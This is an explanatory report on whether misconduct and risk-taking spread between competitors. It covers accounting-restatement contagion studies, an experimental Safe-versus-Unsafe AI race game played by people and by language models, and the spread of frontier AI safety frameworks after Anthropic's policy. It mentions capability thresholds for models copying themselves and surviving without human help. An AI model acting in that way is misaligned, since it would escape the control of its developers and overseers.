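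Kedia and colleagues relied on the order of events. On average, companies had been misreporting for 2.6 years before they announced a restatement. Suppose a company called Elm began overstating its profits in January 2000 and announced a restatement in August 2002. A rival that started doing the same in 2001 could not have got the idea from the announcement, so it either faced similar pressures or found out privately. A rival that started in December 2002 may have been copying Elm. For each industry, the researchers therefore measured the share of companies that had announced restatements in the past year and the share that had begun misreporting but not yet admitted it. They then estimated how much each share added to the chance that another company would start misreporting.

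Kedia and colleagues compared industries where no company had recently announced a restatement (the 25th percentile) with industries where 2.7% of companies had (the 75th percentile). They calculated that companies in the second group were 15% more likely to start misreporting in 1997–99 and 11% more likely in 2000–02. About 2.4% of the companies in the sample started misreporting in an average year, so even a 15% increase amounts to fewer than four additional companies per thousand.

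These percentages are rough because Kedia and colleagues compared the change in each period with the average rate for all twelve years. Misreporting was less common in the early years, so the relative effect was larger then. Their estimates imply that the odds of starting to misreport were about 43% higher in 1997–99 and 15% higher in 2000–02.

Companies were also more likely to start misreporting when others in their metropolitan area had recently announced restatements, but this link was weaker. The link is useful evidence because neighbouring companies are mostly in different industries and do not face the same commercial pressures, although they may still share a local economy.

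If companies were copying, they also seem to have copied the specific type of manipulation. Restatements of revenue predicted new manipulation of revenue, and restatements of expenses predicted new manipulation of expenses. This suggests imitation, but companies in the same industry may also use the same trick because it suits their similar businesses.

Kedia and colleagues suggest that a manager who sees a rival get away with misreporting may think it less risky to do the same, and may also conclude that other managers find it acceptable. They did not expect this to happen with extreme cases. Their analogy is that people who often see others speeding may speed too, but people who hear about a murder do not usually commit one.

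### Did prominence and punishment matter?

Kedia and colleagues also divided the restatements by the size of the company, how it disclosed them and what happened next. For each kind of restatement, the table shows how a company's odds of starting to misreport changed when the share of its industry that had announced one in the past year rose by one percentage point. The percentages are calculated from their published estimates. An asterisk marks a result that is significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time.

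| Restatements in the same industry | 1997–99 | 2000–02 | 2003–05 | 2006–08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By larger companies | +14%* | +10%* | +21%* | +11%* |
| By smaller companies | +46% | +5% | +1% | +1% |
| With a press release | +13%* | +16%* | +45%* | +41%* |
| Without a press release | +34% | +5% | +1% | +2% |
| With action by the regulator | +34% | +4% | +8% | +8% |
| Without action by the regulator | +14%* | +6%* | +2% | +2% |
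| Most severe | +59% | −4% | −3% | −19% |
| Less severe | +13%* | +6%* | +3% | +3%* |

Prominence seems to have mattered from 2000 onwards. New misreporting was more likely after restatements by larger companies and after those that came with a press release, while the others made little difference. In 1997–99, the estimates are higher for less prominent restatements but too imprecise to mean much. "Larger" companies were those with assets above their industry's median, so the result is weak evidence about a single visible leader.

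The evidence on punishment is weaker than Kedia and colleagues' conclusion suggests. They found no significant contagion after restatements that led to action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, and concluded that enforcement deters imitation. But in 1997–99 the estimated increase was more than twice as large with SEC action as without it, and in 2000–02 the two were nearly the same. The SEC acted against only 291 of the 2,376 companies, so the estimates with SEC action are too imprecise to be significant. The results for class action lawsuits, in which shareholders sue together, are almost identical. Punishment may well deter rivals, but these figures would not be surprising if it had no effect.

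For the most severe restatements, the estimates are negative from 2000 onwards, which is consistent with deterrence, but they are also imprecise.

Kedia and colleagues make a similar claim about the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal. The Act required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts and put more emphasis on internal controls. They report that contagion stopped in 2003–05 and returned in 2006–08, perhaps because fear of enforcement had faded. They attribute the pause only partly to the Act, because the SEC's enforcement budget grew at the same time and shareholder lawsuits over accounting became more common.

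However, Kedia and colleagues' estimates for the two later periods are very similar. A company's odds of misreporting were about 8% higher in 2003–05 and 9% higher in 2006–08 if 2.7% of companies in its industry had recently announced restatements than if none had. Only the 2006–08 result is statistically significant. Restatements by larger companies and restatements accompanied by a press release continued to predict misreporting throughout. The contagion therefore seems to have weakened after 2002, but there is little evidence that it stopped and then returned.

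### A second look at the same evidence

All these results depend on knowing when each company began to misreport, and most of the dates came from the companies' own restatements. If Elm's rival had started misreporting in 2001 but later admitted to it only from December 2002, it would look like an imitator even though it started well before Elm's announcement. Kedia and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, but doubted that a company would risk its reputation by admitting only part of the problem.

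Lewis-Western, Seidel and Wilkins (2026), in *Do Cohort Restatements Generate Contagion?*, reproduced the original results but found that they depended on how the key variables were measured. When they reduced the measurement error, the evidence strongly favoured a different explanation, in which companies in the same industry or area had been manipulating their accounts at the same time as the restating company and reported less aggressively after its restatement.

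Lewis-Western and colleagues also tried several other measures of earnings management and found either no contagion or more cautious reporting after a restatement. The shift toward caution was clearest among companies that had previously used accruals liberally. Accruals are income and expenses that a company records before any cash changes hands. Managers have some discretion over them and can use it to make profits look better.

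In the 2015 figures for 2000–02, hidden misreporting elsewhere in an industry predicted new misreporting better than public restatements did. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of hidden misreporting raised the odds of new misreporting by about 24%, compared with 15% for the same move in restatements.

The re-examination deserves more weight than the original study because it reproduces the earlier results and shows that they depend on how the variables are measured. It leaves only weak evidence that companies start misreporting because a rival has publicly admitted to it. The finding that companies misreported at the same time does not rule out imitation, since some may have learned from others before any announcement.

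### Why rivals might become more careful

When one company misreports, investors seem to suspect others in its industry of doing the same. In *The Contagion Effects of Accounting Restatements*, Gleason, Jenkins and Johnson (2008) found that when a restatement lowered a company's share price, share prices also fell at other companies in its industry, especially those with high accruals. Changes in analysts' profit forecasts did not explain the fall, so investors were probably worried about the quality of those companies' accounts. Lewis-Western and colleagues also reproduced this result. A company whose shares have just fallen for this reason has good reason to report more cautiously, even if no regulator has contacted it.

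Analysts may add to the pressure. *Sell side analysts monitoring and firms investment spillovers* (2026) found that companies cut their investment after a peer's restatement, mainly because of close monitoring by analysts who had lowered their forecasts.

Some companies go further and try to show that they are different from a rival in trouble. Wu (2021), in *The Spillover Effect of Financial Restatements on Peer Firms' Stock Repurchases*, found that a restatement made competitors in the same product market 12.9% more likely to buy back their own shares. Wu attributes this to companies with better accounts wanting to set themselves apart from those with worse ones and reduce their risk of being sued.

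Companies may also copy a rival's honesty about past misconduct. *Coming Forward* (2008) found that companies were more likely to restate their earnings voluntarily in response to informal social pressure from others in their industry, and less likely to do so in response to formal sanctions from regulators. If that is right, strict enforcement could discourage misconduct but also make companies that have already misbehaved less willing to admit it.

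### Private channels and false signals

Misconduct can spread long before the public hears about it. A director who sits on two boards may see how one company manipulates its accounts and suggest the same method to the other. Kedia and colleagues cite Chiu, Teoh and Tian (2013), which links earnings management at different companies to shared directors, and a 2009 study of shared directors and the backdating of share options. Other possible channels include shared auditors or lawyers and employees who change jobs.

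Kedia and colleagues' main estimate excludes this kind of copying. If Elm's rival learned the trick from a shared director in 2001, their method would group it with companies that had only faced similar pressures, even though it had copied Elm. A shared auditor is harder to classify because it might pass a trick from one client to another, or it might be lax with all of them, which would be a common cause.

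Rivals can also follow a fraudulent company without knowing about the fraud. If a leading company overstates its profits, its competitors may think the industry is more profitable than it is and invest too much. Kedia and colleagues say this is consistent with a 2013 study by Beatty, Liao and Yu on how fraudulent reporting affects other companies' investment.

Durnev and Mangen (2006), in *Erroneous Accounting and Industry Investment Efficiency*, found that when a company restated its accounts, its competitors lost value, and that the loss was larger for competitors that had invested less efficiently in the past. Investment was also less efficient in industries with more restatements. They concluded that competitors had relied on accounts that later turned out to be wrong.

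The false information may also affect companies that never read the accounts. *Decomposing the Spillover Effects of Financial Restatements on Corporate Investment* (Ditzen, Grieser and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a direct effect, in which companies respond to a peer's disclosures, and an indirect one, in which others respond to those companies' investments. For example, a company might build a factory because a competitor built one after being misled by a third company's misstated profits.

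### What carries over to AI developers

The statistical results do not transfer easily to an industry with about ten developers. Kedia and colleagues needed 57,288 observations, each covering one company in one year, to detect a small effect. Suppose that each of ten AI developers had a 2.4% chance of starting some harmful practice in any year, and that a rival's example raised that chance by 15%, to 2.76%. The example would then cause one additional case about every 28 years across all ten developers. Even a much stronger effect would be hard to distinguish from coincidence.

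The effect could well be stronger among AI developers than among the companies in the accounting studies. Most of those companies had many peers and probably paid attention to only a few, whereas frontier developers watch each other closely. Frontier developers also have many more private connections to each other than typical companies do, because researchers often move between them. If two developers shorten their safety tests in the same month, one may have known about the other's plans.

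Risky practices in AI also tend to be more visible than false accounts. Companies manipulate their accounts in secret and in breach of agreed standards, whereas releasing a model early is public and usually legal. Rivals can see straight away that a developer has done it and how customers respond, rather than waiting 2.6 years for an admission. This should make copying easier, and it also makes it easier to establish who went first.

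The idea that companies learn from what happens to a rival probably carries over best to AI developers. Suppose a developer publicly promises outside testing, skips it, and loses no customers or investors. Its competitors may conclude that they can break such promises with little consequence. But if investors and customers respond by questioning every developer's promises, as shareholders seem to have done with companies' accounts, competitors may test more carefully. That reaction may be enough without a fine or a lawsuit, since the accounting evidence does not show that either is necessary.

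AI developers can also be misled by a rival's claims, much as companies were by false accounts. If a leading developer exaggerates what its new model can do, others may rush to match an achievement that isn't real, and if it exaggerates how thoroughly it tested the model, they may copy a testing routine that doesn't work. Companies that publish false accounts sometimes have to restate them, but many claims about AI models have no comparable correction procedure, so rivals may never learn that the claims they relied on were false.

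## Does a rival's risk-taking lead people to take more risk in an experimental AI race?

In an AI race experiment from July 2026, players chose the risky option more often after their opponent had chosen it. The experiment builds on formal models in which developers gain speed by giving up safety. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical test, but researchers can have hundreds of people run imaginary companies in a race and record every move.

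### When is it worth cutting corners?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

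If two such enemies have skill levels between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own level or the other's, both settle on a safety level of 0.5. If one team then cut its safety level by a percentage point, its chance of winning would rise by about a point. Only half of those extra wins would be successes, so the gain is about half a point. The team would also run an extra point of risk in the half of races it would have won anyway, at a loss of about half a point. The gain and loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to change.

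The chance of disaster is therefore 50% with two enemy teams. With five teams it is 80%, because each team expects to win only a fifth of the time and so has less to lose from extra risk. If the two enemy teams know their own and each other's skill, the chance is 67%. With an enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of skill, two teams would choose full safety. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach a dangerous level gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others.

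*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) divides the race into rounds. In each round, a developer can play Safe, which is slower and costs money, or Unsafe, which is faster but may lead to a setback that wipes out its earnings. The risk of a setback grows with the share of rounds in which the developer plays Unsafe.

Suppose that Unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as Safe development and the prize for winning is far larger than the earnings from any single round. If always playing Unsafe carries less than a 33% risk of a setback, the developers do best when they all play Unsafe, because the extra speed is worth more than the losses. Above about 78%, they turn to Safe play on their own. Between those figures, they would all earn more if everyone played Safe, but developers who copy the strategy that earns others the most end up playing Unsafe. Han and colleagues argued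 that in a short race, regulation is needed only in this middle range.

One strategy in their model starts Safe and then copies the opponent's previous move. It would take an experiment to find out whether people play this way.

### Playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid research. The 340 who finished had passed a comprehension test and played one race against an anonymous stranger. Each player represented a company developing a new technology.

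In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player one step forward, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. If both played Safe, each earned 1 unit, worth two pence, and if both played Unsafe, each earned 2 units. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players won 50 each.

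Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which erased everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game. The table shows how a short race between two imaginary players, Hazel and Rowan, might go.

| Round | Hazel plays | Rowan plays | Hazel earns | Rowan earns | Hazel's steps so far | Rowan's steps so far |
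|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 4 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 6 |

If the race ends here, Hazel wins and has 108.4 units. She played Unsafe in three of the five rounds, so in the 60% version she has a 36% chance of losing them all, which leaves her with about 69 units on average. If she had played Safe in the fifth round, she would have tied with 57 units and a 24% chance of losing them, for an average of about 43. Rowan keeps his 6.6 units because a player who loses the race faces no setback.

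The next table compares the average earnings, in units, of players who stick to one choice for a whole race. The figures are based on Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

| Maximum risk | Both play Safe | Both play Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe opponent | Safe against an Unsafe opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

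At 10%, a player earns more by playing Unsafe whatever the opponent does. At 60% and 90%, a player who must choose once for the whole race earns the most by matching the opponent. Matching an opponent who plays Unsafe can therefore be sensible even for someone who dislikes risk and would much prefer that both played Safe.

### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han publicly registered their main predictions before collecting data, which stops researchers from adjusting their hypotheses to fit the results. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected how often a person played Unsafe to be related to that person's general willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between six gambles.

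The results supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both versions, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% version after seeing that people did not behave as their original model predicted. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in that version, and the difference is statistically significant. But the three versions ran at different times and had different players. South Africans made up 69% of the players analysed in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version, so the lower risk may not be the only reason for the difference.

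### How players responded to their opponents

The most relevant finding on imitation comes from an exploratory analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned only after their main predictions had failed. They used 2,888 choices that 338 players made from the second round onward to estimate how the odds of playing Unsafe depended on what had happened so far. An opponent's Unsafe move in the previous round was the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.640, or 0.607 after controlling for the player's own first-round choice.

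A coefficient of 0.607 means that the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent played Unsafe as after the opponent played Safe. This raises a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to about 65%, and a 30% chance to 44%. The margin of error is wide, from about 1.3 to 2.7 times the odds.

These figures apply only to players who had just played Safe themselves and were roughly level in the race. For players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is larger, at about 2.7 times the odds, although the difference could be due to chance. By the same comparison, players were more likely to play Safe after their opponent played Safe.

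The experiment matched strangers at random, so players had no advisers or former colleagues in common. This rules out some of the shared causes that make real companies hard to study. But the experiment did not assign opponents' moves at random, so a player's Unsafe moves can follow a rival's without being a response to them. Suppose Hazel enjoys risk and plays Unsafe in nearly every round, and Rowan copies her. Most of her Unsafe moves will then follow one of his, even though she ignores him. Adjusting for her first move only partly corrects for this.

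A second analysis, which Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance as a test of risk preferences, allows for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe than others. Its coefficient for the opponent's last move is only 0.282, which would raise a 50% chance of playing Unsafe to 57%, and narrowly misses statistical significance. This analysis may understate the effect, because two players who lead each other into Unsafe play look like a pair that was already inclined that way. People probably did respond to their opponents, but how strongly is uncertain. Pairing players with a computer that chose its moves at random would give a much clearer answer.

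### Did falling behind make people reckless?

The experiment's title suggests that a player's position in the race affected risk-taking, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the effect of the opponent's last move. When both players had just played Safe, each extra step of lead went with about 26% lower odds of playing Unsafe. That result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move (p = 0.113).

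The pattern also does not hold in other situations. When only the opponent had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect of being ahead is close to zero. When the player had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, and players who were ahead were more likely to play Unsafe again. In the simpler analyses, which average over all these situations, being behind is not associated with more Unsafe play.

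Part of the difficulty is that Unsafe moves put players ahead. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, re-examined the same data and found that winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Players may be behind because they were cautious or ahead because they were reckless, so their position partly reflects their habits. To separate the effect of position from that of habits, researchers would have to give randomly chosen players a head start.

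### Four strategies in a simulated population

Fernández Domingos and Han also modeled which of four strategies would spread if people copied the successful ones. Always Safe and Always Unsafe make the same choice every round. Conditionally Safe starts with Safe and then repeats whatever the opponent did in the previous round. Conditionally Antisocial Safe starts with Unsafe and then also copies the opponent's previous choice.

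The model calculates what each strategy earns on average against each of the others. It then simulates 100 players who sometimes compare their earnings with another player's and switch to that player's strategy. The chance of switching is 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × *d*)), where *d* is how much more the other strategy earns and *β* is how strongly players respond to earnings. Players also occasionally change strategy at random.

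When players respond strongly to earnings, Always Unsafe dominates at a maximum risk of 10%. At 60%, the most common strategy starts Unsafe and then copies the opponent, and at 90% it is Conditionally Safe. Always Safe never does well, because an opponent can play Unsafe once, then play Safe, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race at 90%, that single Unsafe move carries a 10% risk of a setback and earns about 99 units on average, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout.

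Conditionally Safe succeeds at 90% partly because only the winner can face a setback. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, it falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. It never wins, so it avoids the setback and earns about 17 units, compared with 7 for a second Always Unsafe player. The game therefore protects a player who follows closely behind a reckless leader, whereas a real company in second place can also have an accident.

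The model matches the experiment only loosely. According to Pham and colleagues, when simulated players respond strongly to earnings, the model predicts Unsafe play 99% of the time at the 10% level, 98% at the 60% level and 2% at the 90% level. People played Unsafe 64%, 56% and 56% of the time. To get close to this, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make the simulated players respond so weakly to earnings that they switch to a strategy earning 50 units more only 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The model then reproduces the small drop in Unsafe play between the 10% level and the two higher levels, but with so much randomness, other sets of strategies might reproduce it too.

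The model also has two kinds of copying. Players repeat their opponent's last move within a race, and between races they adopt strategies that have earned more for others, much as companies in Haunschild and Miner's study copied choices with visibly good outcomes. The experiment provides evidence only about the first kind, because each person played a single race and never saw how other pairs had done.

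### Races between language models and between role-players

Pham and colleagues, who include both researchers behind the original experiment, also had AI language models play the game. Over the first five rounds, Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, to 83% for one of Google's Gemini models, compared with 56% for people. The models also differed in how much their choices depended on the opponent's last move. In a statistical model predicting each move, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive power for people, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and only 4% for GPT-5-nano.

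For Claude Opus 5 the figure was 43%, which is misleadingly high as a measure of imitation. Opus 5 played Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Because it was playing against a copy of itself, both players responded to the risk level in the same way, and a researcher who ignored this common cause would have concluded that they were copying each other.

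The results for AI models are weak evidence of how people behave, and even weaker evidence of how companies behave. In a separate test, a small open model recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues ran races with three to five AI players and found no steady rise in Unsafe play as players were added, but adding players also changed the payoffs.

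Role-playing exercises are closer to real decisions, though their results are harder to measure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play governments and technology companies. The companies usually ended up racing. They often stressed safety to governments but neglected it internally, and those closest to the most powerful AI tended to leave safety until the end. Some signed agreements to hold back but continued in secret.

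These are the recollections of the three people who ran the games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. It therefore shows how a race might unfold, but gives little idea of how likely one is.

### When the danger is shared

In the experiment, an Unsafe player risked only their own earnings, whereas a serious AI accident could harm competitors and the public. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this shared danger does not make developers more careful, because a developer that holds back still suffers if a rival causes the catastrophe. Fear of the catastrophe then gives it no reason to let the rival go first.

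Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similarly bleak result for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. In their model, once the potential market is large enough, companies race to build AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off. Dividing the same resources among more companies in the model also shifts money from safety to speed.

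Other researchers doubt that racing is always the best response. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race too, so a developer or country overestimates the benefit if it counts only its own gain in speed. In *AI Safety and Competition* (2026), by Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, the advantage of being first can lead companies to release AI too early, but a company may also wait to learn from what happens to a rival that has already released. The experiment could not test this second response, because its players knew the exact risks from the beginning and had nothing to gain by waiting.

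### Two strangers and a visible leader

Because the players knew all the rules, they could not learn anything about how dangerous the technology was from an opponent's Unsafe move. The move only showed that the opponent was willing to race. If players matched it for that reason, they were keeping up with a rival. The experiment therefore provides no evidence about whether developers copy a rival because they think it knows more than they do.

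The experiment also didn't test the effect of prestige. Both players were anonymous and had the same resources, and neither had a reputation that the other could admire. A developer that watches OpenAI or Anthropic knows a great deal about that company and can choose to follow a different one, whereas each player had only one opponent to follow.

The stakes and players also differed from those in a real AI race. The winner's prize was worth £2, and most players had probably never managed a technology company. Executives might be more careful because they have more time, expert staff and a reputation to protect, but investors and far larger prizes might make them race harder. A closer test of whether people imitate a visible leader would use at least three players, give one of them a record of past wins that everyone can see, and have a computer choose that player's moves at random. If the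 others matched that player more often than they matched an equally fast player without such a record, prominence itself would be affecting whom they copied.

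## Did other developers copy Anthropic's safety policy?

Anthropic's safety framework is probably the clearest test of whether AI developers copy a cautious practice. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish one, said it wanted others to follow, and later claimed that they had. Most of its American rivals now have a framework too, but they had other reasons to write one, so it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's example added.

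### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 19 September 2023. It covered catastrophic risks, which Anthropic (2023) defined as devastation that an AI model directly causes, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. A chess program would be ASL-1. Anthropic rated Claude 2, its model at the time, as ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet seem to add much risk.

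Each higher level starts at a capability threshold, an ability that requires stricter safeguards. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or passed at least half of a set of tasks that test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic would then need security good enough that criminals or terrorists would be unlikely to steal the model. The model could be released only if world-class experts had tried to get seriously dangerous help from it and failed. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic promised to pause training or delay the release.

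Anthropic also promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. It aimed for the tests to give a warning at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. For example, if a model would become dangerous at 600 units, the tests should give a warning at 100. If the model passes a test at 99 units, the next test comes at 396, which is past the intended warning point but still below 600.

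Anthropic told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like all frontier developers to adopt safety policies like its own. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a race to the top in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Anthropic hoped that competition would speed up safety work, because if every developer had to meet safety requirements before moving on, the first to solve the safety problems could also be the first to release.

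### How the idea spread

Amodei credited the idea for Anthropic's safety policy to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose testing team, ARC Evals, later became a separate organisation called METR. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, METR helped Anthropic write the policy and had also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before release. But Amodei himself proposed the safety levels, and he spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months.

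A week after Anthropic published its policy, METR published its own outline, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR argued that a good policy should state which abilities would be too dangerous, which protections the developer needs, how it will test, what it will do if the protections fall short, and how outsiders can check. METR thought such policies could appeal both to people who consider AI extremely dangerous and to people who think it is too early to worry, because a developer would stop only if its tests found a problem. It hoped that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months.

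| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2023 | Leading developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, make voluntary safety commitments at the White House |
| September 2023 | The British Technology Secretary asks developers to set out their safety policies |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
| 26 September 2023 | METR publishes its outline |
| 26 October 2023 | OpenAI announces that it will write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy" |
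| 27 October 2023 | Six developers publish their answers to the British request |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes the policy as its Preparedness Framework |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| 21 May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| February 2025 | The Seoul signatories' deadline for publishing a framework |

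The Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Four more companies signed later.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework as of December 2025. They are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, the chip maker Nvidia, the coding start-up Magic, Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that the number more than doubled in 2025, so at most five companies had a framework when the year began.

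### What the frameworks share

The first frameworks from the three developers have the same basic design, though they differ more in the details. Each sets out dangerous abilities to look for, tests to find them and the safeguards required if they are found.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | Numbered safety levels for the whole model | Low, medium, high or critical for each risk | "Critical Capability Levels" for each risk |
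| Main risks | Misuse, especially for weapons and cyberattacks; autonomy and self-copying | Weapons, cyberattacks, persuasion, autonomy | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, automated AI research |
| Testing | Every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Every twofold increase in effective compute | Every sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning |
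| If safeguards fall short | Pause training or delay release | No release above medium; no further development if the risk stays critical | Hold release or development, or take other precautions |

A shared design is weak evidence of copying, because any sensible plan for a dangerous technology would include limits, tests and safeguards. Shared arbitrary details would be stronger evidence, but the rivals took few of them from Anthropic. Neither used its numbered levels, and all three chose different amounts of computing power between tests. OpenAI deliberately chose a different name, as it explained in its update for the British summit, reproduced in AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk*. That choice at least shows that OpenAI knew about Anthropic's policy or METR's proposal when it planned its own.

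The three-month interval in both Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks is the detail most likely to have been borrowed. Both companies used it to catch improvements that come from adjusting a finished model instead of training a larger one. However, Google DeepMind could have chosen the interval without taking it from Anthropic, because three months is an ordinary business quarter and METR had offered developers sample language for their policies.

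OpenAI's wording suggests that it drew on METR rather than Anthropic. *Frontier risk and preparedness*, in which OpenAI announced its plans, lists "autonomous replication and adaptation" as one of four dangers. METR uses the same term, while Anthropic's policy mostly refers to "autonomous replication" or "self-replication". In a 2026 governance framework, OpenAI says that its approach draws on a proposal first introduced by METR. This is some evidence of METR's influence, although a company may find it easier to credit a non-profit than a competitor.

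Anthropic may also have borrowed ideas from other developers. Its original definition of ASL-3 did not specify how skilled a would-be attacker had to be. OpenAI's December 2023 framework set one of its thresholds at helping anyone with basic training in a relevant field to create a weapon. The later edition of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes has a similar threshold, which refers to people with "basic technical backgrounds". Biosecurity experts who advised both companies could have suggested the same test, so the similarity is not clear evidence of copying either.

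The three developers also came to solve a less obvious problem, each in a different way. If a developer measures the added danger of its model against whatever is already available, each dangerous release by a rival makes the developer's own model look safer. In 2023 Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the comparison, specifically to avoid a race to the bottom. OpenAI's 2025 framework compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind's compares its models with a world without generative AI. Anthropic may have drawn its rivals' attention to the problem, but a careful policy team could also have noticed it without help.

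Companies that published later seem to have borrowed from several sources. Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, rates risks as low, medium, high or critical, as OpenAI did in 2023. Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic, uses "Critical Capability Thresholds", a name much closer to Google DeepMind's term than to Anthropic's. Risk managers in many fields use words like these, so neither choice is conclusive, but any vocabulary the later adopters did copy was not Anthropic's.

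METR lists nine common elements across the twelve frameworks. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, ways of holding themselves accountable and plans to update the policy. Eleven describe how they will protect their models from theft. Only nine set capability thresholds, and eight say when they would stop developing a model. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI don't say when they would stop. Cohere's framework is mostly about different harms, such as malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination.

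METR's count is limited as evidence of imitation because METR originally proposed these policies and had recommended most of the elements it looks for. The count measures how far companies have adopted METR's idea of a good framework, regardless of who they learned it from.

### Would they have done it anyway?

In a February 2026 review of what its policy had achieved, Anthropic (2026) claimed that the policy "did encourage" other companies to adopt somewhat similar standards, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". The frameworks are broadly similar. OpenAI's came 90 days after Anthropic's, which fits the claim, but Google DeepMind's came almost eight months after, which is longer than most people would mean by "a few months".

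It is harder to establish that Anthropic's policy encouraged other developers to adopt theirs. Anthropic made that claim when it announced a weaker policy without its old pause commitment, so it had a reason to show that the original had done some good. But it also admitted in the announcement that other hopes for the policy had failed, which makes its account more credible than if it had listed only successes.

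OpenAI had enough time to develop its framework in response to Anthropic's policy. It announced its plan 37 days after Anthropic published and finished the framework about seven weeks after that. Anthropic's leaders had needed about three months to develop theirs, so OpenAI could have started from nothing in September and still finished by December. It could also have begun earlier. METR wrote in September that it had been consulting with "several parties" about such policies, but it did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

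OpenAI was also under pressure from governments. Its October announcement mentions the White House commitments and the British summit but not Anthropic. The British government had asked developers to describe their policies in nine areas. The first area listed in the UK Government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was "responsible capability scaling", which meant setting out in advance which risks a developer would monitor and when it would slow down or pause. Anthropic and METR had proposed something very similar.

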